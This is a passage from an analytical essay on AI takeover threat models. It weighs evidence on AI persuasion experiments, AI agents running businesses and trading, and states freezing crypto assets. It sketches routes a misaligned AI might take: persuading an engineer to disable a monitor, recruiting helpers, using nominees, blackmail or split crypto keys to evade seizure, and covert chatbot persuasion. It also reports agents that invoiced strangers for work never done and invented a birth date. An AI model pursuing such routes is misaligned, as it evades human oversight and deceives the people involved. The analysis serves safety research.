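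This evidence partly supports both sides of the argument about digital routes. Much of the profit disappeared as other people learned about the patterns, but on average plenty remained for years after the patterns were published. An AI would also keep its methods secret, so the patterns it found might stay profitable for longer. But it would still have to trade, and large trades change prices by themselves.

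An incomplete software update did serious damage on 1 August 2012 to Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission published its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight had installed new code in stages over several days for the system that sent its orders to the exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Knight had later moved the part that counted how many shares the function had bought or sold, and had never retested the rest. The new code reused the switch that had once turned the old function on.

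Seven of Knight's servers worked correctly when the market opened, but the eighth kept sending orders because it had no working check on whether customers' orders had already been filled. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and short positions of about $3.15 billion in others, and lost more than $460 million. Its computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

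A careful AI would probably have checked the eighth server, but it would have had no better way than Knight to undo what happened next. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10%. A simulator that replays yesterday's prices leaves out the effect of large orders on prices, because yesterday's prices don't respond to today's orders. Small test trades also miss this effect, so what an AI earns from them may not predict what it would earn by trading a lot.

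### Where trials really are cheap

The pessimist can reply that an AI could run many small experiments instead of experimenting on a whole market. It could send slightly different messages to a million people, or place thousands of trades too small to move a price, and keep whatever worked. Companies already do this. Between 2013 and 2015, the website Upworthy ran thousands of randomised tests that showed readers different headlines for the same article and counted the clicks.

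Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, used these records to compare reasoning about people with data on what they did. They took pairs of headlines with a clear winner and asked AI models which one readers had preferred. A small open model was right 53.7% of the time, barely above chance, while Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, was right 72.1% of the time. After they trained the small model on clicks from earlier tests, its accuracy on later ones rose to 86.5%. A model less than a tenth of its size, also trained on the clicks, beat every frontier model they tried that had not been trained on them.

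This supports the pessimist where trials are plentiful. An AI with records of real behaviour would not need a deep understanding of people to predict which of two headlines they will click. But it also shows how much the strong model lacked without those records. Even the trained model picked the best headline in a test, usually from about four, only 46% of the time. On a different task, predicting how long people would watch a short video, every model that relied on text alone performed close to chance.

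Such trials also need large samples. If one headline gets clicks from 1.0% of readers and another from 1.2%, an experimenter needs about 43,000 readers for each headline to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. A popular website can get that many readers in a day, but there are not enough comparable elections for a trial of that size.

### Rehearsing on simulated people

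An AI might try to get around this by experimenting on simulated people. A language model can play a survey respondent when given a description of a person and a message to react to. With enough simulated respondents, the AI could test a policy or a rumour thousands of times without anybody noticing.

In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants and had GPT-4 simulate the experiments. Its predictions correlated strongly with the 469 real effects, including those from studies unpublished when its training data ended. It did about as well as the combined forecasts of a group of people. In 15 much larger studies that compared many interventions, the correlation was weaker, though similar to that of pooled expert forecasts.

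GPT-4 was better at ranking messages by effect than at estimating the size of those effects. In a commentary on the study, the economist Steve Bickley notes that the model predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. He also warns that simulated respondents may be least reliable for fast-moving events and for people who are poorly represented online. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy across 276 experiments in real settings, but weaker performance on those involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas.

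GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones trained to predict human behavior should do better. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments and improved their predictions for studies outside the training data. A forecaster who knows that a model doubles every effect can also halve its answers, but working out the right correction requires data from real people in a similar situation, and no such data exist for an unprecedented event. Realistic answers can't replace that check. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) found that simulated responses can closely resemble human ones and still be wrong about what an intervention changes.

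The errors may also make a plan look easier than it is. Jung and An mention research in which simulated customers resisted only half as much as real people who had decided not to buy. An AI that rehearsed a recruitment campaign on such customers would probably be too confident.

Simulating particular people is harder than simulating average behaviour. Researchers have used long interviews or hundreds of survey answers to build "digital twins", models that each imitate one real person. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) describes one set, based on 2,058 Americans, that predicts held-out answers with 71.7% accuracy, close to 88% of the consistency people show when they answer the same questions twice. When Wang and colleagues reconstructed 12 behavioural studies with these twins, the twins could reproduce average effects while revealing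 little about who would differ from the average. An AI trying to predict which official will take a bribe would need that information.

To simulate a crowd, an AI must also model how people influence one another. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared groups of AI agents with groups of people in a cooperation experiment, and found that the groups could behave similarly overall even though individual agents behaved differently from individual people. That resemblance might not hold if the rules changed, for the reason Lucas gave. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) repeated the Music Lab design with AI agents and found that they, too, are prone to follow one another. According to *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), few researchers check whether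 a simulated society behaves the same way after reasonable changes to the wording of the prompts or the agents' memory. An AI could run those checks itself. If the results varied, it would know not to trust them, but it would still not know what real people would do.

### Events that happen once

Retries help most when one attempt barely changes the conditions for the next. Testing headlines on readers comes close to this, because the readers are interchangeable and someone who ignores a headline doesn't warn the others. Statisticians call such trials exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference. Many small frauds and sales pitches are similar, at least until banks or newspapers notice a pattern.

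An election, a bank run or a seizure of power cannot simply be repeated, because each attempt changes some of the conditions it depended on. Voters and rival parties learn from a campaign, and the next one may be years away. By the end of a bank run, the bank may have closed or the government may have guaranteed its deposits. People who fail to seize power usually lose the positions that let them try. Crowds make repetition harder still, because whether one person joins can depend on how many others already have, as when depositors watch each other during a bank run.

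An AI could practise some parts of a large event. A campaign, for example, can test thousands of advertisements before polling day. An AI could also try the same scheme in many companies or countries and hope that news of a failure didn't spread. But it could not test in advance how the parts would work together once opponents saw them. People win elections and carry out coups without a rehearsal, so an AI might too. It would have to rely on being good at them the first time, and it could not make up for bad luck by trying again.

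The retry formula given earlier keeps p, the chance of success, the same after every failure. That is a fair approximation for headlines, and even a pessimistic one from the AI's point of view, since it learns from each batch of results. For social steps it can be badly wrong. Suppose that every failure which doesn't expose the plan still puts people on their guard, and so halves the chance that the next attempt at that step will work. Keep the exposure chance, d, at 0.05 and the plan at 20 steps, with each new step starting afresh:

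| Chance of success at the first attempt | Chance of finishing if p stays fixed | Chance of finishing if each failure halves p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 0.07% |

The halving is an invented figure, and real reactions could be weaker, as the slow decay of stock-market patterns suggests. But the comparison shows that a low chance of exposure isn't enough. The halving hurts the less competent agent far more, because that agent was relying on retries. If wariness also carried over from one step to the next, both agents would do even worse.

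One-off events also make it hard for an AI to know p, its chance of success. The patient AI that Bostrom and Karnofsky describe waits until it is nearly sure to win. It could measure how often it succeeds at breaking into a particular mail server or getting strangers to click a link. But it would have to infer its chance of seizing power from history and simulations. If it estimated that chance at 95% when it was really 50%, it would have no safe way to discover the error.

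## How far AI persuasion reaches and how long it lasts

Persuasion is easier to test than a seizure of power, because researchers can ask people what they think, let an AI argue with them, and ask again. Several teams have done this with thousands of people at a time and found that a chatbot can change many opinions in about ten minutes. It is less clear how much this would help a misaligned AI, because most participants talked to the chatbot because they were paid to, and researchers usually measured their opinions on the same day.

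### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on British adults, with a total sample of 76,977. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 AI models for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The positions covered 707 issues. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, the strongest models moved opinion by roughly 9 to 12 points.

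In these experiments, using personal information to tailor the argument to the participant added less than half a point to its persuasive effect, although many people fear that an AI will persuade them by knowing all about them. Training a model with ten times as much computation added about 1.6 points, but two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

The researchers also found a fairly cheap way to make a small model more persuasive. They trained a second model to predict how persuasive a reply would be, had the chatbot draft at least 12 replies at every turn, and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of the much larger GPT-4o. An AI with a few rented computers could probably do the same if it had data comparable to the 56,283 conversations with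 real people that the researchers used.

Instructing models to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than either. Models that made more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, but they also got more of those claims wrong. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, because a model told to invent information made more of them without moving opinion any further. With every setting chosen to maximize persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate an average shift of 15.9 points, and 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start.

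Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear benefit from tailoring. They found none from interaction either, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found a conversation to be 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message.

Opinions about famous politicians are harder to move. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had AI models argue for a candidate before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that favoured Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that the conversation raised support for the model's candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100. That is still large for politics, where they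 say advertising usually shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point.

The shifts in Canada and Poland reached 10 points. According to The Star's *Studies* (2025), David Rand, a senior author, said that roughly one in ten people there switched their vote. This probably overstates what one AI can do, because the published effects of about that size compare people who talked to an AI arguing for one side with people who talked to an AI arguing for the other. Compared with their earlier answers, Canadians became about 5 points more likely to choose Mark Carney after talking to the AI advocating for him, and 7 points more likely to choose Pierre Poilievre after talking to the AI advocating for him. When the researchers told Poilievre's AI advocate to avoid facts and evidence, the shift toward him fell to about 2.5 points.

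Nature Asia (2025) noted that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it isn't clear how the results carry over to a real campaign. A referee raised the concern, in the review file for Rand's *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, that people who choose to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to new arguments than other voters.

### AI against debaters and fundraisers

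Campaigns can already hire people to argue with voters, so it matters how AI compares with skilled human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) arranged 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people, without telling them whether their partner was a human or a machine.

Some of the human persuaders were ordinary survey workers. Others had finished in roughly the top tenth of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation. The professional canvassers, from a British fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

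| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | Further points AI moved it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tournament entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for two more four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by about a point, which could be due to chance, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

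A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. The gap in persuasiveness between the AI and the coached debaters closed only when the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Under these limits, the AI's conversations contained about 12 checkable claims, down from 37. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that its advantage came from the volume of information it could deliver. Listeners were poor at spotting errors, and whether they thought their partner had lied had almost nothing to do with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

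Bengio and colleagues compared a superhuman persuader to an adult persuading a child. The AI in these experiments was more like a well-prepared debater who writes very quickly. It might lose some of its advantage in speech, since 294 words take about two minutes to say aloud. AI may still discover the irresistible kinds of manipulation that Bengio and colleagues worry about, but these experiments showed no sign of them.

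In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after their conversation. The canvassers, whose firm had raised £824,297 for the charity in earlier years, increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. This counts somewhat against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion, but they meant persuading people to act against their own interests, and giving a few pence to a children's charity hardly goes against anyone's interests. The canvassers may also be more persuasive in person than when typing.

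### What is left after months

All of these effects fade. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and in the American election experiment, about a third did.

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people who had talked to the AI models, debaters and canvassers. Of these, 2,782 rated the same political positions again, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI had moved this group by 12.9 points, of which 1.9 points (14%) remained. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. People from the charity experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

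These figures suggest that the shift in opinion fades quickly at first and then slowly. If people kept only 40% of the shift from each month to the next, about 0.01% of it would remain after ten months, rather than the estimated 14%. The comparison is rough, because the experiments used different models and the true remainder could be between 0.4 and 3.3 points, but a little of the change does seem to last.

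The fading of persuasion is less of a problem if an AI needs people's support on only one day. An AI trying to swing a referendum, for example, could hold its conversations in the final week. Fading is a bigger problem for keeping power, because the AI would have to keep renewing its support. It might have the chance, since many people talk to chatbots every day, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

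### From opinions to actions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether conversations with AI models could lead people to act. The models talked to British adults about eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The two experiments collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, the persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment it also raised donations to the organisation behind the petition by about 8 pence.

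Methods that changed opinions more did not reliably produce more signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. Neither figure is reliably different from zero. Of the eight strategies, supplying facts about the issue changed minds most and raised signing least, though still by 16 points. The strategy that raised signing most, by 24 points, let the model combine several methods, such as working up from small commitments or getting people to plan how they would act.

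The measured correlation of 0.05 comes from only 15 combinations, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The correlation also compares methods of persuasion, so it doesn't show that people act regardless of what they believe.

In the same study, the conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, but the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had. An AI looking for helpers might therefore do better to find sympathisers and urge them to act than to try to convert opponents.

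### Open and covert persuasion

In these experiments, the researchers chose the topic and made sure people discussed it. A chatbot secretly trying to influence its users would have to wait for the topic to come up, or raise it and risk looking strange. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with a chatbot they had built. They had American voters use it for four weeks, then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

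For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Velez and colleagues report the results in standard deviations, which measure a shift in opinion against how much people's opinions normally vary. The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. If opinions follow a bell curve, the covert shift would move someone from the middle of the population to just past the 51st percentile, and the open one would move them to the 64th. In a yes-or-no vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the researchers estimate a shift of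 1 percentage point from the covert persuasion and 21 from the open conversation, though the 1-point shift could easily be due to chance.

One reason for the small covert effect is that many people never received the message. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of the treated users had not yet met the subject. The researchers then added an economic news story and some suggested topics to everyone's screen, but 40% of the treated group still never met it. To estimate the effect on people who did receive the argument, they divided the overall effect by the increase in the share of people receiving it, which was 51 percentage points:

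0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

That is still only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. A passing mention is a weak argument, and the covert mentions typically totaled 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. Some of the effect may also have worn off before the final survey. The effect was larger, about 0.1, among people whose conversations in the last 24 hours before the survey had offered an opening for the subject, though that comparison was not planned in advance.

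The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and because it comes up easily in talk about jobs and money. Bengio and colleagues suggested that an AI might push public opinion towards more data centres and less regulation of AI. Many people probably have no firm views on those either, so the result makes that plan look less likely to work.

The treated group was also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues point out that a company whose chatbot argued more forcefully would be easier to catch, because outsiders can keep sending the chatbot the same questions and see whether its answers become more political. A misaligned AI would face the same problem, which resembles the trade-off Maschmeyer describes in hacking, where doing more damage makes an operation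 harder to hide.

A less restrained AI might still do better, because the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions and told it to avoid arousing suspicion. Earlier in the study, they paid users to discuss social media with a chatbot that quietly favoured it. This moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. Hidden bias can therefore work when people have a reason to discuss the subject, but users rarely raise politics unprompted. Elections or voting featured in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026.

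For mass opinion, the number of people an AI reaches matters as much as its skill. A rough estimate is:

shift in the population = share of people reached × shift among those people × share of the shift that lasts

Suppose an AI got 5% of voters into an open conversation a month before an election and moved their votes by 10 points, and 40% of that shift lasted until election day. The result would shift by 0.05 × 10 × 0.4 = 0.2 percentage points. That could decide a very close election, but controlling a country would take much more, including getting the AI's supporters to act together. Reaching half the voters would shift the result by 2 points, but other parties would probably notice and argue back, perhaps with their own AI. These experiments didn't test what happens when the same person hears from two equally capable AIs on opposite sides.

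### If the plan needs only a few people

Pessimists can accept all this and reply that an AI may need to persuade only one engineer to switch off a monitor, or a few officials to approve a contract, rather than sway public opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues mention a similar worry, that misaligned AI systems could persuade their auditors. Average effects on survey participants can't settle whether such a plan would work, because that depends on whether anyone in a useful position is unusually easy to persuade.

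The retry formula shows how much would depend on the people who say no. Suppose that one in twenty of the people an AI approaches agrees to help, and that one refusal in twenty exposes the plan. The AI then has a 51% chance of finding its first helper before that happens:

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.51

If only one refusal in a thousand exposed the plan, the chance would be 98%. An AI that needed forty helpers would have a 47% chance at that same rate, and practically none if one refusal in twenty exposed the plan. These numbers are invented, and an AI could improve its odds by starting with harmless requests or by using a different false identity for each person, so that a report would not reveal the wider plan. An AI already working inside a company might not have to approach anyone, since staff would ask for its advice every day.

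However, an AI that needs one particular official can't move on to the next person, as it could if any sympathetic stranger would do. The right person may also know the subject well, as a security engineer would know a good deal about why the monitor was there. In the experiments with debaters, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less.

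Long relationships might make persuasion easier. The persuaders and listeners in those experiments were strangers, but messages from people we know can be unusually effective. Someone who has confided in an AI for years might trust it as they would a friend. The users in Velez and colleagues' study had their chatbot for only about 12 weeks. Those who trusted it beforehand were persuaded somewhat more than those who didn't, but the difference could be chance. A user's colleagues and family would usually have known them for longer than the AI had, and could argue against what it asked for.

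The experiments provide the least evidence about whether an AI could persuade people to take personal risks. Participants gave up small sums of money or an email address, and nobody asked them to deceive an employer or break the law. Both Hackenburg teams caution that their results may not apply when the stakes are higher. Researchers could hardly test this directly, because they would have to persuade people to commit real crimes. An AI that couldn't persuade people to take such risks might still be able to pay them to do so, if it had money and could spend it.

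## Turning digital money into control, and how states block it

An AI could get money by earning, trading or stealing it, but in 2026 AI agents were still poor at earning and trading. *Make Me a Million-Bench*, by Andon Labs, a company that has AI agents run real businesses, tested earning directly. Three of the strongest public models started five businesses each, and every business got $1,000, a bank account, a debit card and a web browser. After 77 hours, all 15 had lost money.

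| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

These losses leave out the cost of running the models. GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it attempted very little, as Faisal points out in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 found customers for building-permit reports and same-day funeral programmes, but only 1.7% of clicks on its advertisements led to sales, compared with about 4% typically for businesses run by people.

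Three days is a short time to build a business, but longer trials have also gone badly. Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000 to open a shop in San Francisco. Five months later the balance was down to $60,000, and a visiting reporter found the shop empty, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). An AI-run café in Stockholm makes fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days the AI costs at least as much to run as the café takes in, according to Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026).

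Models do better with simulated customers. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which simulates a year of running a vending-machine business, GPT-6 Astra finishes with about $15,500 on average. Its successor sold nothing to real people. The tasks differ, but the contrast resembles the reality gap in robotics.

A misaligned AI could be dishonest, but crude dishonesty didn't make money either. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each got $300 and were told to make as much money as possible. Providers blocked one agent for sending too many emails, so it invoiced strangers a total of $12,431 for work it hadn't done. Another sent so much spam that someone complained publicly. After 72 hours the seven had no revenue and had cost nearly $3,200, mostly for computing.

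Trading looks like a better fit for an AI, since a trader doesn't have to find customers. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) had six models trade through replays of three periods on the American stock market. None of the 91 runs showed statistically significant skill after accounting for movements in the market and in broad groups of shares. Two runs of the same model that differed only in a random setting ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, so a single good result is weak evidence of skill.

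Agents trading real money did worse. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) followed 3,505 accounts in which copies of one model traded highly speculative crypto tokens for three weeks. Partly because of high fees, the median account lost about half its value and only 16% made a profit. At one point nearly half the active agents bought the same token within an hour, an example of how copies can make the same mistake together.

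There is some contrary evidence. *When Agents Trade* (2025) found that some agents made money in live markets, though none did best in every market. Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Trading Loop*, report that a practice account returned 34.5% while an S&P 500 fund returned 14.4%. However, the account was running on fixed fallback rules, so its return is weak evidence of the AI analysts' skill.

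AI agents may well become competent at business soon. Customers already pay for their work, but the money goes to AI companies. For an AI acting on its own behalf, theft currently looks more promising than business, because human hackers already steal billions online and AI agents are good at much of the work involved.

### Whose name is on the account

An AI has no legal personality, so it can't legally own property, sign contracts or sue. Bank accounts, companies and land have to be in the name of a person or an organisation. Andon Labs' founders signed the lease on Luna's shop. Luna chose the shop's two workers, but Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs is their formal employer.

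Sign-up forms cause a smaller version of the problem. During the 77-hour test, Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false birth date, while Gemini 4 Neon twice made one up. A misaligned AI could use stolen documents or a generated face. That might be enough to open a small account, but banks ask more questions about large sums, including where the money came from.

Like many criminals and tax evaders, the AI could use a nominee, someone who holds property in their own name on another's behalf. But a nominee who keeps the money has no reason to fear a lawsuit from an AI. A nominee paid $200,000 a year to hold $10 million would need 50 years of fees to match what they could steal immediately. The AI could threaten blackmail, keep the passwords to itself or spread the money among many nominees, but each additional nominee is another person who might reveal the arrangement.

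Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has argued that a company might not need a nominee. Someone would set up a limited liability company, write into its operating agreement that it must follow a program's decisions, and then leave the company without members. Courts probably wouldn't accept this for long, and many American states dissolve a company that stays without members. Even if it worked, the company would need a bank willing to deal with it.

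Cryptocurrency gets around some of this. Whoever has the private key, a secret number that authorises transfers, can spend the coins, and a program can store a key as easily as a person can. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to a chatbot called Truth Terminal, and admirers later sent it tokens worth millions on paper. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, kept control of the wallet, though this wasn't technically necessary. An AI with its own key could hold a fortune without anybody's permission. Buying land or power stations with it would be harder, because sellers usually want ordinary money from a buyer they can identify.

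### Where authorities can stop the money

Money in a bank is a claim on the bank, so a government with authority over the bank can stop it from paying. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments immobilised about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, roughly half the total. Much of the money was in securities at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds them for banks and governments. Nobody disputed that Russia owned the reserves, but it couldn't spend them, despite its army and nuclear weapons. Russia still had the gold it stored at home, and it continued the war.

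Crypto exchanges, where people swap coins for ordinary money, can block funds much as banks do. Most large exchanges check their customers' identities. Most blockchains also record every transfer publicly, so an exchange can often tell that coins came from a theft.

The issuers of some coins can freeze them before they reach an exchange. A stablecoin is a digital token tied to a currency such as the dollar, and the company that issues it can usually freeze the tokens at any address. On 29 October 2026 hackers took about $6.36 billion from the exchange Binance, most of it in about 20 minutes. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) reports that Tether, the largest issuer, froze $971 million of its tokens 37 minutes after the main theft. Another issuer, Circle, froze $823 million three minutes later.

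The analytics firm TRM Labs reported that nearly $2.7 billion had been frozen by the next day. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* credits part of this to the Arbitrum Security Council, an elected committee with emergency powers over one blockchain. Even a network without a single owner may have people who can freeze funds. The thieves still held $2.4 billion in assets such as ether and bitcoin, which have no issuer to freeze them.

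A quicker thief might have swapped the stablecoins for ether before anyone reacted, but spending $1.8 billion on ether within minutes would probably have pushed its price up sharply, much as Knight Capital's accidental orders moved share prices. An AI can send orders faster than a person can, but it still needs other people to be willing to sell.

Authorities can also take coins that have no issuer if they get the private key. In May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which runs a major fuel pipeline to the American east coast, paid hackers a ransom of 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million. The FBI followed the payment on the public ledger, and a month later it got a warrant and used the private key to seize 63.7 bitcoin, worth only about $2.3 million because the price had fallen. The FBI didn't reveal how it had got the key.

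In October 2025 American prosecutors asked a court for the forfeiture of about 127,000 bitcoin, then worth some $15 billion. They tied the coins to Chen Zhi, chairman of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, whom they accused of running guarded scam compounds where trafficked workers carry out online fraud. The US government already had the coins when the prosecutors filed the case. The prosecutors didn't explain in the filing how the government got them, but blockchain analysts matched them to coins that had left a mining business called LuBian in 2020. LuBian's software had apparently produced keys weak enough to guess.

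An AI that is good at cryptography would be unlikely to use weak keys. It would still have to store them somewhere, and if it used a rented server, the police could seize the server or the server's owner could copy the disk. Splitting a key among machines in several countries would make the key much harder to obtain.

### Money that got through

North Korea's theft from the exchange Bybit in February 2025 shows how little authorities may recover. The hackers compromised the laptop of a developer at a company whose platform Bybit relied on, and took $1.46 billion, according to Fortune (2026). *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* explains that they tampered with the interface Bybit's staff trusted when approving transfers, without breaking the code that protected the coins.

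Most of what the thieves took was ether, and within a month they had converted 86% of that ether into bitcoin. An early count by the security firm Arete found only about $43 million frozen. In April 2025, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said 3.8% was frozen, 68.6% was still traceable and 27.6% could no longer be traced. Tracing the coins was little help to Bybit because it didn't provide the key needed to move them.

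The outcome at Binance was better, probably in large part because the thieves took so many stablecoins. By 22 November about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, was frozen, and $2.35 billion remained in wallets linked to the attack, according to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026). Another $149 million in bitcoin had gone into coinjoins, which combine many people's payments so that outsiders can't easily tell whose coins went where. Frozen tokens also still have to be recovered, and the first major recovery, reported on 2 December in The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026), was $28 million, less than half a percent of what Binance had lost.

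North Korean thefts have grown quickly despite asset freezes. The country's hackers stole at least $2.02 billion in 2025, out of more than $3.4 billion stolen across the crypto industry, according to Chainalysis figures reported by Payment Expert (2025). TRM Labs counts $7.4 billion in 2026 through October, and $12.8 billion since 2017.

States under sanctions also use crypto for ordinary payments. In March 2025, American and European authorities took down Garantex, a Russian exchange under sanctions, and Tether froze about $28 million in Garantex's wallets. Much of the business moved to a successor, Grinex, and to A7A5, a rouble-backed stablecoin issued by a company in Kyrgyzstan. Western governments sanctioned A7A5 too, but its issuer does not want to freeze its customers' funds. Tens of billions of dollars moved through A7A5 in its first year.

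### Sanctions on code that runs itself

Tornado Cash is a program on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes people's coins. A user deposits a fixed amount and later withdraws the same amount to a new address, so that outsiders can't easily connect the deposit to the withdrawal. In 2020 its developers gave up the ability to change its core code, which has since run without an operator. The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, saying that users had laundered more than $7 billion through it, including $455 million that North Korean hackers had stolen.

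Six users challenged the sanctions in court. The relevant law lets the Treasury block property in which a foreign person or organisation has an interest. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the unchangeable code was not property, because nobody could own it or keep others from using it. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

The sanctions still worked to some extent while they lasted. Circle froze its tokens at the listed addresses, the website GitHub removed the code, and use of the mixer fell. Prosecutors also pursued the developers. A Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering in 2024, and the following year a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, though it couldn't agree on the more serious charges. Nobody can imprison an AI, so governments would put pressure on the people who worked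 with it or hosted its software. The ruling on the sanctions might help an AI hide its coins from governments, but it doesn't help the AI own things like a factory, because code that belongs to nobody can't hold legal title.

### What North Korea already had

The hackers who robbed Bybit and Binance did nearly everything over a network, as an AI would, but they then depended on other people. *North Korea stole $2 billion in crypto in 2025, Chainalysis says* describes launderers moving the money in amounts under $500,000 and relying heavily on Chinese-language services. The Bybit money would need about 2,900 transfers of that size. Software could make them in an afternoon, but someone has to be willing to accept the coins in exchange for something useful. RUSI's *North Korea turns to crime networks, mules to launder stolen crypto* (2026) describes stolen money passing through organised crime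 networks, human intermediaries and cash.

North Korea is in a strong position to deal with such people. They have done business with it for years, and cheating a government that has agents abroad is dangerous. It also earns money from citizens who take remote jobs under false names, so it doesn't depend on theft alone. The goods it buys with this money can go to ports and factories where no foreign court can seize them. Fortune reports that the stolen billions will fund its military and nuclear programmes, which already have staff, buildings and suppliers.

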